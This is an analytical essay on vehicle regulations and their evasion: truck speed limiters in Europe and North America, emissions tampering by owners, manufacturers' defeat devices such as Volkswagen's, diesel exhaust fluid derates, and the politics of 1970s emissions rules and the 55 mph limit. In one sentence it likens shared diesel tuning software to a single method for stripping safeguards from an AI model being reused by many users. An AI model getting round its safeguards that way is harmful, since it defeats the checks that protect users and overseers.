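The emissions estimate has the same weakness, since it depends on how fast the vehicles would have gone without limiters. The researchers fed records of individual vehicles' speeds into an emissions model and estimated that limiters reduced carbon dioxide from trucks on motorways by less than half a percent and from buses by nearly 2 percent. Emissions from buses fell more because buses travel faster, and air resistance rises steeply with speed. If the vehicles would otherwise have gone 5 km/h faster, the combined reduction would be 5 percent instead of about 1. An earlier Commission report concluded that limiters would lower fuel consumption by 3 to 11 percent, which looks optimistic unless trucks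 would now be going much faster without them.

### Britain's crash rates before and after

Britain had crash figures from before limiters became compulsory. In Trucknews' *Pushing the Limit*, Hayley Bowen of the UK Department for Transport gives the number of trucks involved in motorway crashes for every 100 million kilometres trucks travelled.

| Trucks involved in motorway crashes per 100 million km | 1991 | 2002 | Change reported by the department |
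|---|---|---|---|
| All heavy goods vehicles | 6.4 | 4.3 | −34% |
| Articulated trucks | 6.7 | 3.9 | −42% |

Every articulated truck had a limiter by 2002, but the figures for all heavy goods vehicles include some lighter trucks without one. The rate fell further for articulated trucks, as one would expect if limiters helped. Bowen concluded that limiters had "clearly played a part", but accepted that other causes, such as growing congestion, may have contributed.

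Speed limiters probably played a small part in the drop. Crash rates fell for many reasons in the eleven years between the two measurements. For example, anti-lock brakes became compulsory on new commercial vehicles in the early 1990s, according to Britain's Road Haulage Association. Articulated trucks may also have benefited more than lighter ones from better brakes or safer operators. The drop is much bigger than Transport & Mobility Leuven's model predicts. Even with the higher assumed speeds, the model gives a reduction of only 21 percent in fatal crashes and 7 percent in all injury crashes.

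The British government was the only one in the EU to vote against the 2002 extension of limiters to lighter trucks, arguing that the benefits would be hard to quantify realistically. After losing the vote, it delayed the rule until 2008 for lighter trucks that stayed within Britain.

### Journey times, fuel and competition between hauliers

The most obvious drawback of a limiter for hauliers is longer journeys. The evaluation found no major increase in journey times, which fits the small change in speed it assumed. A 500 km motorway trip takes about 11 minutes longer at 87 km/h than at 90 km/h. A limiter adds more than half an hour to the same trip for a driver who would have done 100 km/h on an empty road, but congestion, loading and compulsory rest breaks also affect when a truck arrives.

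Operators told the researchers that the limiters saved them money. Fuel use became easier to predict, and tyres and brakes lasted longer. Some Danish companies set their limiters at 85 km/h, below the legal cap, to save more fuel. If slower driving saves operators money, they were better off without some of the speed they lost.

Limiters did not lead manufacturers to fit smaller engines. The Italian transport ministry reported that engines had become more powerful, and suggested that hauliers wanted to keep up their speed while climbing or fully loaded. A truck that can hold 90 km/h uphill has a higher average speed than one with the same cap that slows to 60. It is unclear from the evaluation how much of the increase in power came from the rule, since engines were improving anyway.

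Transport & Mobility Leuven concluded that the Europe-wide cap had also put international hauliers from different countries on more equal terms, because a company could no longer gain business by letting its trucks break the speed limit unless it disabled the limiters. The UK Department for Transport warned in 2003 that if Britain refused to apply the extended rule, operators elsewhere in the EU could claim damages for the resulting competitive disadvantage.

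The cap affected some hauliers more than others, though. Johan de Mol of the University of Ghent surveyed 1,050 drivers and 67 transport companies. Many drivers liked the limiter because they could drive at a safe speed without their employer punishing them for late deliveries. Owners of one or two trucks were more likely to object, since they charged low prices and hoped to make up for it by driving faster and working longer. The cap removed an advantage for small operators who relied on speed, while a large company may have other ways to compete, such as better planning or cheaper fuel.

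Customers could avoid the speed cap by buying vans, which did not need limiters. Between 1995 and 2010 the number of vans in Europe grew by 60 percent and the number of light trucks by 25 percent, according to Transport & Environment, a campaign group that responded to the evaluation's survey. The group argued that EU law had made vans artificially attractive. But van drivers were also exempt from the rules on working hours, the recording device that enforces them, some road charges and special licence requirements, and online shopping increased demand for small deliveries. Most survey respondents saw no link between limiters and the kinds of vehicles people bought, and the researchers could not isolate one.

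By 2013, few of the people consulted wanted to change the speed cap for trucks. Among government respondents, 82 percent favoured keeping it and none wanted it raised. Among industry groups and other organisations, 59 percent favoured keeping it and 5 percent wanted it raised. Opinion was more divided on extending limiters to vans, which 29 percent of government respondents and half of the others supported.

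### Four minutes to overtake

The most visible drawback of limiters is that one truck can take a very long time to pass another. Small errors in the limiters may give two trucks with the same legal cap top speeds of 90 and 88 km/h.

Suppose each truck is 16.5 metres long. The faster one pulls out 50 metres behind the slower one and moves back in when it is 50 metres ahead. It has to gain both gaps and both lengths:

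50 + 16.5 + 16.5 + 50 = 133 metres

A truck limited to 90 km/h is only 2 km/h faster than a vehicle doing 88 km/h, so passing it takes about 239 seconds and 6 km. If the truck could briefly do 98 km/h, it would pass in 48 seconds and 1.3 km, but the limiter prevents this.

A truck driver who overtakes gains about a minute and a half for every 100 km driven at 90 km/h instead of 88. Meanwhile, a car that would have gone 120 km/h may have to follow at 90. Each car stuck behind the truck for the full 6 km of overtaking loses a minute, so a dozen such cars lose 12 minutes in total, while the truck driver gains about two minutes in an hour and a half at the higher speed.

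The slower truck's driver could shorten the delay by easing off to 80 km/h. The pass would then take 48 seconds instead of four minutes, and the slower truck would arrive only about four seconds later. But the driver has no personal reason to slow down, and may find it tiresome to do so for every truck that comes up behind.

The problem has been common enough to be known as "elephant races", and an earlier Commission report listed it as the main drawback of limiters. Its effect depends partly on the number of lanes, since cars can use the third lane of a three-lane motorway. Bowen said that vehicles with limiters made up less than 10 percent of British motorway traffic and had little effect on the speed of other vehicles on three-lane roads, though probably more on two-lane ones. Britain banned vehicles that had to have limiters from the outside lane of motorways with three or more lanes.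 Denmark and Hungary have also restricted overtaking by trucks.

Dekra, a vehicle inspection company, proposed letting drivers briefly switch off the limiter to overtake. Transport & Environment argued instead that identical limiters would end overtaking by trucks, because no truck would be faster than another. But workshops did not set limiters precisely enough for this, and trucks would still differ in speed on hills.

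Some drivers also complained that limiters made trucks bunch together. Chris Lamb, a British truck driver who campaigned against limiters, told Trucknews that trucks used to spread out because they had different top speeds. Once they all had the same top speed, they travelled close together in long lines, so a single crash could involve many vehicles. Lamb also said that drivers who could no longer save time on the motorway would speed through villages, where a 90 km/h cap has no effect. Both effects are plausible, but none of these studies measured how often they happened.

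### North American truckers divided

Canadian officials used simulated traffic to estimate the safety effect. According to Transport & Mobility Leuven, Transport Canada reported in 2008 that a cap of 105 km/h, which Ontario made compulsory in 2009, would reduce an index of crash risk by an average of 16 percent in free-flowing traffic. A cap of 110 km/h reduced the index less, and a cap of 90 km/h reduced it most. The index describes how simulated vehicles behave, so it can't show how many real crashes a cap would prevent. Transport Canada also looked for evidence from Britain, Sweden and Australia, but found that none had evaluated limiters before or after introducing them.

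In the United States, part of the trucking industry asked for the restriction. The American Trucking Associations, a trade group, petitioned the government in 2006 to cap the speed of heavy trucks. Schneider National and nine other member companies filed a separate petition. Some companies already limited their trucks' speed to save fuel, so a national cap would have changed little for them while slowing their faster competitors.

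The government took a decade to respond with a proposal and withdrew it nine years later. FMCSA and NHTSA describe this history in their withdrawal notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025). FMCSA, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, regulates trucking companies. In 2016 the two agencies proposed speed limiters for vehicles above 26,000 pounds (about 11.8 tonnes) and asked for comments on caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph.

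The proposal looked worthwhile on the agencies' own figures. They estimated that a 65 mph cap would save 63 to 214 lives a year, worth $716 million to $2.4 billion, and save another $848 million in fuel and emissions. Annual costs ranged from $209 million to $1.56 billion, depending on the cap. If the savings are also annual, the lowest estimate of the benefits of a 65 mph cap roughly equals the highest cost at any of the three speeds.

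But the agencies had estimated only how much less severe crashes would be at lower speeds, not whether there would be more or fewer of them. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, and many individual drivers argued that there would be more, because cars would come up behind slower trucks and take risks to pass them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety replied that trucks and cars already travelled at different speeds and that slower trucks would cause fewer injuries.

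Independent drivers also stood to lose income, because American truckers have usually been paid by the mile. A driver who slows from 70 to 65 mph covers 50 fewer miles in ten hours at the wheel, a loss of about 7 percent. The agencies acknowledged that their rule could put small owner-operators at a disadvantage in some circumstances and reduce their profits. As in Belgium, people with one or two trucks stood to lose more than large fleets.

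FMCSA announced in 2022 that it would revive the proposal, this time for trucks whose engine computers could already limit their speed. It received 15,638 comments, of which more than 15,000 included objections and about 300 offered some support. Opponents were strongly motivated, but people who write to an agency are not a representative sample of truckers or other drivers.

The agencies withdrew both proposals in July 2025. Their main safety argument was that they still could not say whether limiters would increase or reduce total crashes. Some commenters had cited falling crash rates in countries that required limiters. The agencies replied that limiters might not have caused the decline and that American drivers, trucks and traffic might differ. The first point is fair, because the European and British figures are weak evidence that limiters caused the decline.

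The agencies also pointed to automatic emergency braking, which might prevent some of the same crashes. This could reduce the benefit of limiters, but it is a weaker reason to expect none, because emergency braking doesn't prevent every collision and a slower truck still hits less hard. They noted that fleets could already limit their own trucks. But a fleet that does so alone may lose customers to faster competitors, which is one reason a trucking company might want a rule that covers everyone.

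Other reasons concerned costs that the agencies could not estimate. Slower trucks might deliver fresh produce late or delay the cars behind them. If each truck traveled fewer miles a day, companies might put more trucks on the road to move the same freight, which would use more fuel and expose other drivers to more trucks.

The remaining objections were legal and political. All three proposed caps were below the speed limit on many American roads, including rural interstates in more than half the states. The agencies thought a federal cap would undercut those states' right to set their own limits, and accepted that it might conflict with the 1995 law that repealed the national speed limit. The notice also cites President Donald Trump's orders to reduce regulation generally.

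The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that limiters don't work. In 2016 the agencies lacked evidence about the number of crashes, and they still lacked it in 2025.

### An exemption for electric vans

The European Union still requires speed limiters on trucks and buses, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting electric goods vehicles between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes (*Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The proposal is part of a package of simpler rules for the car industry. According to Ragonnaud and Wainstain (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, the package is the ninth set of such simplifications since 2025.

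The Commission based its case on battery weight. An electric van's battery can push it over 3.5 tonnes, so it needs a limiter when a diesel van carrying the same load doesn't. The Commission argued that this discourages businesses from buying electric vans and makes it harder for manufacturers to meet their carbon dioxide targets. It expected no conflict with road safety policy because modern vans have driver assistance systems that did not exist when the EU extended the rule in 2002. These include intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the local limit.

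In its briefing *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) opposes the exemption. It argues that a vehicle's weight should determine its safety rules, whatever powers it, because heavier vehicles hit harder. It reports that crashes involving light goods vehicles killed 2,630 people in the EU in 2018, or 11 percent of all road deaths.

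At the same speed, a 4.25-tonne van has 21 percent more kinetic energy than a 3.5-tonne one, so it is somewhat more dangerous. But speed matters more than this difference in weight. A van doing 120 km/h has 78 percent more kinetic energy than the same van at 90 km/h, and diesel vans are already allowed to go that fast where the road's speed limit permits.

The EU could also treat the two kinds of van equally by requiring limiters on both. Transport & Mobility Leuven modelled this in 2013 and estimated that limiters on vans would prevent 16 to 28 percent of fatal motorway crashes involving them, or 40 to 70 crashes a year. A cap of 100 km/h would also reduce vans' carbon dioxide emissions outside towns by about 4 to 5 percent. Like the estimates for trucks, these rely on assumed speeds. Still, they suggest that limiting vans would improve safety about as much as limiting trucks has, whereas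 the proposed exemption would require limiters on fewer vans.

The exemption was not yet law in early December 2026. By March, national governments were negotiating a second compromise text, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, asked in its *Exemption for N2 electric vehicles from speed-limiter requirements* that any exemption remain conditional and that the Commission evaluate it after a certain period.

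On 4 November, three European Parliament committees voted 105 to 39, with 21 abstentions, to back the wider package, including the exemption, and added a requirement for periodic evaluation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026), the full Parliament was due to vote in December on its position for negotiations with national governments.

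## Inspections and enforcement cases: owners and makers who undid the rules

When a rule makes a vehicle perform worse, its owner has a reason to undo the change. Removing a speed limiter or an emissions control may restore speed, power or fuel economy, while removing a seat belt restores almost nothing. Manufacturers have a similar motive, because a truck that burns less fuel is easier to sell.

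### Cars with their controls disconnected

From 1978 to 1990 the EPA ran surveys to find out how many owners had tampered with their emissions controls. For its *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980), inspectors examined 2,499 vehicles. They classed a vehicle as tampered if someone had removed or disabled at least one control, and as "arguably tampered" if they saw signs of tampering but couldn't be sure. The Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985) reported a later survey of 4,426 cars and light trucks in 14 cities, from the 1975 to 1984 model years.

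| Inspectors' verdict | 1979 survey | Survey reported in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 18.0% | 22% |
| Arguably tampered | 46.5% | 29% |
| Malfunctioning | 2.2% | 4% |
| In order | 33.3% | about 45% |

If the 1979 vehicles were a random sample, the 18 percent figure would have a sampling error of only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The cases inspectors were unsure about add far more uncertainty, since counting them all as tampering would raise the 1979 share to almost 65 percent. The share of unsure cases also fell sharply between the two surveys, perhaps because inspectors had become more willing to decide, so the rise from 18 to 22 percent is poor evidence that tampering had increased.

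Owners could also ruin a catalytic converter just by using leaded gasoline, a practice regulators called misfuelling. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) cites a 1983 EPA survey in which about 15.5 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded.

Studies that used other methods got different results. *Vehicle Misfueling in California During 1979* (1980) reported a misfuelling rate of only 1.6 percent, almost all at self-service pumps, where no attendant was watching. That survey was done during a gasoline shortage, when drivers may have bought whatever they could get, and the cars were newer than those of 1983. *Patterns of Vehicle Misfueling in 1981 and 1982* (1984) used fuel diaries from 5,000 families across the country and concluded that misfuelling was widespread. People may leave illegal purchases out of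 a diary, so this method is more likely to undercount misfuelling than to exaggerate it.

Many of these owners gained little. According to the EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), regular leaded gasoline was about 7 cents a gallon cheaper than regular unleaded, but misfuelling cost the owner about 19 cents a gallon in extra maintenance and lost engine performance. The owner therefore lost about 12 cents on every gallon, or more if the 19 cents already allows for the cheaper fuel. But owners saw the saving at the pump, and the maintenance bills came later.

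Many drivers also believed that an engine needed lead to run well, and *Tampering with auto emissions* describes motorists who wrongly hoped tampering would improve their car's performance. In Fleming and Campbell's tests, the converter had no measurable effect on fuel economy, and the gain from removing the other controls came with careful retuning in a laboratory. An owner who just disconnected a part could expect a much smaller gain. Beliefs about lost performance seem to have driven tampering at least as much as the actual loss did.

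The GAO's *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979) concluded that actively enforcing the rules against individual owners would need a large staff and would probably be impractical for the federal government. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded gasoline by about 90 percent by January 1986. It did this mainly to protect children's health, but it also hoped the extra refining cost would shrink the price gap that tempted drivers to buy it. EPA officials thought only a complete ban might end fuel switching, and Congress later banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996.

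### Diesel pickups

The largest recent estimate of tampering by owners comes from the EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), which is based on sales records for software that lets a diesel pickup run with its emissions controls removed. The EPA counted each sale as one truck because sellers usually lock each copy to a single vehicle.

Company records confirmed 352,109 sales from 2009 to 2019. Some records came from distributors who sold only part of a product's total, so the EPA assumed that those records covered 25, 50 or 75 percent of the product's sales and scaled them up. This brought the estimate to 557,478 trucks, or about 15 percent of the diesel pickups that makers had built with these controls. The confirmed sales alone come to 9 percent.

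The true share could be higher, because the EPA had no sales figures for 12 of the 57 product lines it knew about and left out owners who had changed their engine's software but kept the hardware. It could also be lower, because the EPA compared eleven years of sales with the trucks registered in 2016. Some altered trucks had probably left the road by then, and some buyers may never have installed what they bought. The EPA said it was not estimating how common tampering was nationwide.

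Since the 1980s, manufacturers had more than doubled the power of diesel pickups while cutting their nitrogen oxide emissions by about 98%. Some owners removed the emission controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, and others wanted more power or better fuel economy. The EPA roughly estimated, from the model years that each tampering product fitted, that about half of the tampering happened by the time a truck was three years old. Few trucks need major repairs by that age, which suggests that many owners wanted better performance.

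A small number of altered trucks can cancel much of a rule's benefit. In EPA tests, pickups emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide without their emissions controls as with them. Even at 30 times, altering one truck in 29 would double a fleet's nitrogen oxide emissions. The EPA calculated that the altered trucks would have the same effect on air quality as adding more than 9 million legal ones.

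The EPA estimated that 26 percent of North Dakota's diesel pickups from 2003 or later had lost their emissions controls. Rates were very low in states that routinely inspect or test vehicles, and below 3 percent in California, according to Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant*. California differs from North Dakota in many other ways, and the EPA worked out where the trucks were using invoices from only 18 cases. Still, inspections probably explain much of a gap this large, because an owner whose truck can't pass a test may be unable to keep using it legally.

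### Disabled speed limiters

Few inspection figures on disabled truck limiters in Europe have been published, although the Council foresaw tampering when it wrote the 1992 directive. British speed records show that almost all five-axle trucks were travelling below the cap in 2002, so few of their drivers can have been using a disabled limiter to go faster, at least where speeds were measured.

Extra engine power is harder to notice than extra speed. A truck doing 100 km/h among others doing 90 stands out, and the device that records its driver's hours also records its speed. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency thought it realistic that owners had electronically altered a third to a half of new diesel cars. It couldn't verify this, because sellers were reluctant to give sales figures and Danes could also buy devices for altering the cars from foreign websites.

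Making a control impossible to remove can also hinder legitimate repairs. In 1986 the British transport minister Peter Bottomley told Parliament that there still seemed to be no practical way to stop tampering with trucks' fuel-injection equipment while allowing genuine adjustments (Hansard (1986)).

### Manufacturers who cheated the test

A manufacturer can undo a rule in every vehicle it sells without its customers knowing. In October 1998 the US government announced settlements with seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel and Volvo. The government said the companies had sold about 1.3 million engines with software known as defeat devices. The software kept nitrogen oxides low during the official test, but in steady highway driving it switched to settings that saved fuel and produced up to three times as much pollution.

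The engines used less fuel on the highway but polluted more there than in the official test. Fuel economy matters a great deal to trucking companies, so a maker whose engines stayed clean on the highway would have risked losing customers to rivals. Regulators could detect the extra pollution only by measuring engines outside the test conditions.

The companies denied breaking the law. They paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, or about $64 an engine. The government estimated the total cost of the settlements at about $1 billion, most of it for developing cleaner engines.

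Volkswagen's case became public in September 2015. The company had secretly installed defeat devices in around 11 million cars worldwide, according to the car news site The Autopian. Running the nitrogen oxide controls fully on the road would have used more fuel, worn out parts sooner or required drivers to refill a tank of exhaust fluid more often, depending on the model. Customers got a car that was cheap and convenient to run, and most believed it was also clean.

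According to *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution* (Davenport, 2020), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, first alerted the EPA to Volkswagen's emissions. It had commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road, and two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The researchers used portable equipment that the university had developed as a result of an earlier enforcement case, under the 1998 settlements that required engine makers to test trucks on the road.

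Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and agreed to pay another $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. About 590,000 of the cars were in the United States, so the fine and settlements come to roughly $7,300 per U.S. car, more than a hundred times the 1998 penalty per engine. Volkswagen spent billions more buying back and repairing cars.

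Other manufacturers have been caught since. Cummins, which had also settled in 1998, put defeat devices on more than 600,000 Ram pickups, according to the EPA. It paid a record penalty under the Clean Air Act and must repair at least 85 percent of the trucks within three years or pay more. Hino, a Toyota subsidiary, pleaded guilty in March 2025 to fraud involving its diesel engines and cannot import them into the United States for five years. Cummins built many of its engines before Volkswagen's plea, so these cases don't show that large fines fail to deter.

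Court files cover only discovered schemes, so they can't show how many manufacturers cheat. But they give exact counts of the vehicles in each case, which are rarely available when owners make the alterations. Davenport points out that no single company is behind the altered pickups, so the total is much harder to measure. Drew Kodjak, who led the group that exposed Volkswagen, thought the pickups were a far worse source of pollution in the United States than Volkswagen's cars.

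### Cutting power to enforce maintenance

Most American diesel trucks built since 2010 spray a fluid into the exhaust to help turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Owners have to keep buying this fluid, which does nothing for the engine's power. To make sure owners used it, the EPA had manufacturers program trucks to lose power or speed (truckers call this a derate) when the fluid ran out or the system stopped working.

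The emissions standards of the 1970s reduced engine power for every buyer. A derate is meant to reduce it only for owners who neglect the emissions system, but that system sometimes fails or gives false readings. Movin' Out's *At Iowa State Fair, EPA Administrator Zeldin Announces Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF)* reports that many vehicles slowed to as little as 5 mph within hours of a fault. A trucker who had filled the exhaust fluid tank and followed the rules could lose days of work.

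In August 2025 the EPA told manufacturers they could soften the penalty. *EPA announces end to 5-mph DEF derates for new and existing trucks*, in Trucks, Parts, Service, describes one schedule in which the engine loses 15 percent of its torque, or turning force, after 650 miles or 10 hours, and 30 percent after 4,200 miles or 80 hours. The truck slows to 25 mph only after 8,400 miles or 160 hours. A trucker who drives ten hours a day would have sixteen days to have the fault repaired before the truck slows to that speed.

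Manufacturers have since offered less restrictive software for over a million engines, according to an EPA timeline (2026). Lockridge (2026), in *DTNA Software Update Gives Truckers More Time Before DEF Derates Take Effect*, reports that Daimler's North American truck business is updating about 330,000 trucks. In March 2026 the EPA said that manufacturers could replace the sensors that check the quality of diesel exhaust fluid with ones that measure nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Because the new sensors measure the pollution itself, they could reduce false alarms without giving up enforcement.

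On 9 July 2026 the agency went further and proposed replacing the required power cuts on new engines with visible or audible warnings to the driver (EPA 2026). Manufacturers could still cut power where needed to prevent engine damage, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman in *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-Era Heavy-Duty Truck Rules*. The firm also says that the existing power cuts could continue through model year 2028, and that some of the later warnings would be 90-second sounds.

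Environmental groups objected that a warning would give owners too little reason to comply. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), eight organisations estimated that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles on the road ran without the fluid from 2027 to 2055, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles would rise by as much as 38 percent, causing between 16,200 and 37,300 early deaths. If 20 percent did, they estimated that emissions would rise by as much as 372 percent.

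Those shares are assumptions about owners' behaviour, not forecasts. But the 2 percent case looks low compared with the EPA's own figures for pickups, whose owners broke the law in larger numbers while enforcement was fairly active. The objectors say the EPA did not estimate how much emissions would rise.

Ending power cuts could also reduce one kind of tampering. Some owners remove the whole emissions system because they are tired of maintaining it, and a truck that stops because of a faulty sensor gives them another reason. Which effect is larger depends partly on how many power cuts come from false readings and how many from neglect. The EPA demanded failure data from 14 manufacturers in February 2026 and was still reviewing it in July. Fixing the sensors first would have been more cautious, because it would have helped careful owners without letting others run out of fluid and keep full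 power. The final rule was still pending in mid-November, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026).

### Fewer prosecutions

The government also reduced the legal risk of tampering. On 21 January 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to drop criminal cases over devices that defeat emissions controls. According to CBS News, the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations. Two months earlier, President Trump had pardoned Troy Lake, a mechanic who had spent seven months in prison for conspiring to disable emissions controls on diesel trucks.

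The Justice Department's argument depends on how the Clean Air Act treats the software that monitors a vehicle's emissions system. A defendant had argued in an appeal that the Act doesn't require anyone to maintain this software, so tampering with it can only be a civil offence. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed, writing that Congress had wanted vehicles to meet emissions standards in everyday use as well as when new.

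The change has already helped one convicted company, Rudy's Performance Parts. In March 2026 a court ended its probation and cancelled its unpaid fines, according to the company's lawyers at Sidley (2026). The government did not oppose the request.

Tampering remains illegal, and the government can still seek civil penalties of $45,268 for each altered engine and $4,527 for each device, according to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting* (2026). A company that sold 10,000 devices could in theory owe about $45 million. How well these penalties deter tampering depends heavily on how many civil cases the EPA brings. The EPA settled more than 70 cases, covering over a million devices, in the few years before its 2020 report.

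### What predicts evasion

An owner who thought only about money would remove a control if

value of what comes back > cost of removal + chance of being caught × penalty

The expected penalty for a private owner has usually been tiny. In 2020 the maximum federal penalty for an individual was $4,819 for each act of tampering, but the EPA mostly pursued manufacturers, sellers, repair shops and commercial fleets. If one owner in a thousand had to pay the maximum, the average would be less than $5 per owner.

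The performance owners regain by removing a control predicts their behaviour less well than this formula suggests, since many drivers in the 1980s ruined their catalytic converters and ended up worse off. How easy the control is to remove seems to matter more. Drivers needed no skill to fill up with leaded gasoline or to break the 55 mph limit. Software has made removal easier for diesel owners because one programmer's work can be used on thousands of trucks, much as many users can apply one method for stripping safeguards from an AI model.

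The comparison between states gives the best evidence about detection. Owners in North Dakota and California could buy similar trucks and gain similar power by altering them, but far fewer Californians seem to have done so. A Californian with an altered pickup has to bring it in for inspection. Making violations visible isn't enough to prevent them, since anyone with a radar gun could see drivers breaking the 55 mph limit, but the police could stop only a few of them.

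## Hearings, polls and votes: which restrictions lasted

People who disliked a rule could also ask politicians to change it. American carmakers lobbied throughout the 1970s and won long delays, but the emissions standards survived. The 55 mph limit had majority support in every Gallup poll from 1974 to 1982, yet Congress relaxed it in 1987 and abolished it in 1995. The European Union has required speed limiters on trucks for more than thirty years.

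### The campaign against the 1975 emissions standards

The Senate passed the Clean Air Amendments of 1970 unanimously and the House passed them 374 to 1, according to Indie Auto's *Was the Environmental Protection Agency run by 'zealots' in the early-70s?* (2024). Carmakers had little prospect of repeal. Chen and colleagues report that the companies complained of high costs, poor fuel economy and poor drivability more than they called the standards impossible or unnecessary. But in 1972 General Motors' vice president for environmental affairs, Ernest Starkman, told a Senate hearing that the strict 1975 limits "do not appear to be warranted", either for health or to prevent damage to plants.

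On 13 March 1973 Chrysler ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times warning that the standards could add as much as $1,300 to the cost of owning and driving a car for five years, compared with a 1970 car. The figure included equipment, fuel and maintenance. Chrysler also warned that cars would not run as well. It wanted looser limits like California's, and the oil company Mobil argued for the same in an advertisement headed "The $66 billion mistake". Chrysler was smaller than its two main rivals and had less to invest. Some people suspected it of stalling because it was spending only 10 to 16 percent as much on emissions research as those rivals.

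The EPA replied with a fact sheet, which the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works printed in the record of its April 1973 hearings. The agency expected equipment for 1976 cars to cost about $350 at most and fuel economy to fall by 10 to 12 percent, while the industry had warned of up to 30 percent. It had estimated the extra fuel for a 1973 car at less than $25 a year. Scaling that up gives a total of less than $550 over five years, not counting maintenance, well under half of Chrysler's figure. The agency had no comparable figure for the benefits because nobody had yet reliably put a dollar value on the health gains.

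Even the EPA was too pessimistic about fuel economy. It expected 1975 cars to use about as much fuel as 1973 cars, but the catalytic converter made them more economical. Chrysler's total is harder to check because the company assumed that the original limits would take effect in 1975 and 1976, and they never did.

Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the hearings, answered Chrysler by recalling a White House meeting in November 1969, where the government told the four main American carmakers that it wanted large reductions in emissions by 1980. Chrysler's president attended, and General Motors' president said afterwards that the industry could do this if it had enough time. By Muskie's account, the 1970 law adopted the same standards and only set an earlier deadline.

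Congress later delayed the full limits to 1980 and 1981, which was roughly the timetable carmakers had heard in 1969.

At the same hearings William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's Administrator, admitted that the 1973 cars had drivability problems, including trouble starting. He attributed these to changes in the engine and expected the catalyst to add no more. He also complained that people now blamed the standards for every fault in a car: "Nobody ever produced a lemon in the past." Drivers could not easily tell how much of their engine trouble came from the rules and how much from bad workmanship.

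### Delays and forecasts

The delays pleased few people. Time reported that Ruckelshaus's 1973 suspension angered both carmakers, who thought his interim limits too strict, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who called it "capitulation". In 1975 the EPA had to decide whether to allow another year's delay. Its officials said this might be the toughest set of decisions the agency had yet faced, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record.

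By then carmakers had a new argument for freezing emissions limits through 1981. Automotive Fleet reports that they wanted the freeze so they could keep their promise to President Gerald Ford to improve fuel economy by 40 percent by 1980. The EPA granted the extra year. Its timeline, *Milestones*, records that Congress also postponed the limits in 1974 and 1977 at the industry's request.

These postponements probably helped the standards survive. If Congress had insisted on the original dates, carmakers might have had to sell much worse cars or stop making some models, and voters would have had more reason to want the law repealed. By 1981 engineers had the three-way converter and computer control, which let them meet tighter limits with less harm to engine performance.

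The standards also cost less than some carmakers had predicted. In a comparison cited by Chen and colleagues, the EPA's forecasts for emissions controls fell within about 20 percent of the actual cost, while manufacturers' forecasts ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high. At the top of that range, a company would have forecast $240 for a system that actually cost $100.

The EPA was judging its own forecasts in this comparison, and outsiders can't easily check the result because carmakers treat their costs as trade secrets. Chen and colleagues conclude that regulators' forecasts were usually too low and manufacturers' too high, with the manufacturers further off. For the 1981 limits, the EPA expected a car to cost $388 more than in 1979, while General Motors expected $529 and Ford $596, all in 2002 dollars. Lobbying can explain forecasts that were too high, but others were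 50 percent too low, so some of the error must have come from pricing technology that engineers had not finished designing.

In the early 1980s opponents tried and failed to roll back the standards for 1983 and later cars. The limits stayed almost unchanged until Congress tightened them in 1990. By the early 1980s carmakers had already paid to design the new systems and equip their factories, so repeal would have saved them less than in 1973. Some may also have preferred a settled rule. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, writes that companies in the 1970s could see uncertainty about regulation as a greater threat than the regulations themselves.

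### A popular speed limit that most drivers broke

Congress made the 55 mph limit permanent in a highway bill that became law in January 1975, months after the oil embargo ended. According to GAO, the permanent law recognised safety as a benefit alongside fuel savings. The public seemed to support keeping the limit, and the Transportation Research Board lists the results of six Gallup polls on the question.

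| Year | Favour | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| 1977 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| 1979 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| 1980 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| 1981 | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| 1982 | 76% | 21% | 3% |

Support stayed about the same from 1981 to 1982, even though the share of respondents who said police had stopped them for exceeding 55 mph rose from 19 percent to 29 percent.

But many supporters did not obey the limit. In a 1979 survey, 63 percent of drivers wanted a limit of 55 mph or lower on major highways, but 48 percent said they usually drove that slowly. In Georgia, 72 percent of people agreed that the limit saved lives and 70 percent that it saved gasoline, yet 56 to 69 percent of vehicles on the state's roads exceeded it. GAO compared speeding to smoking, which people continue even though they know it may harm them.

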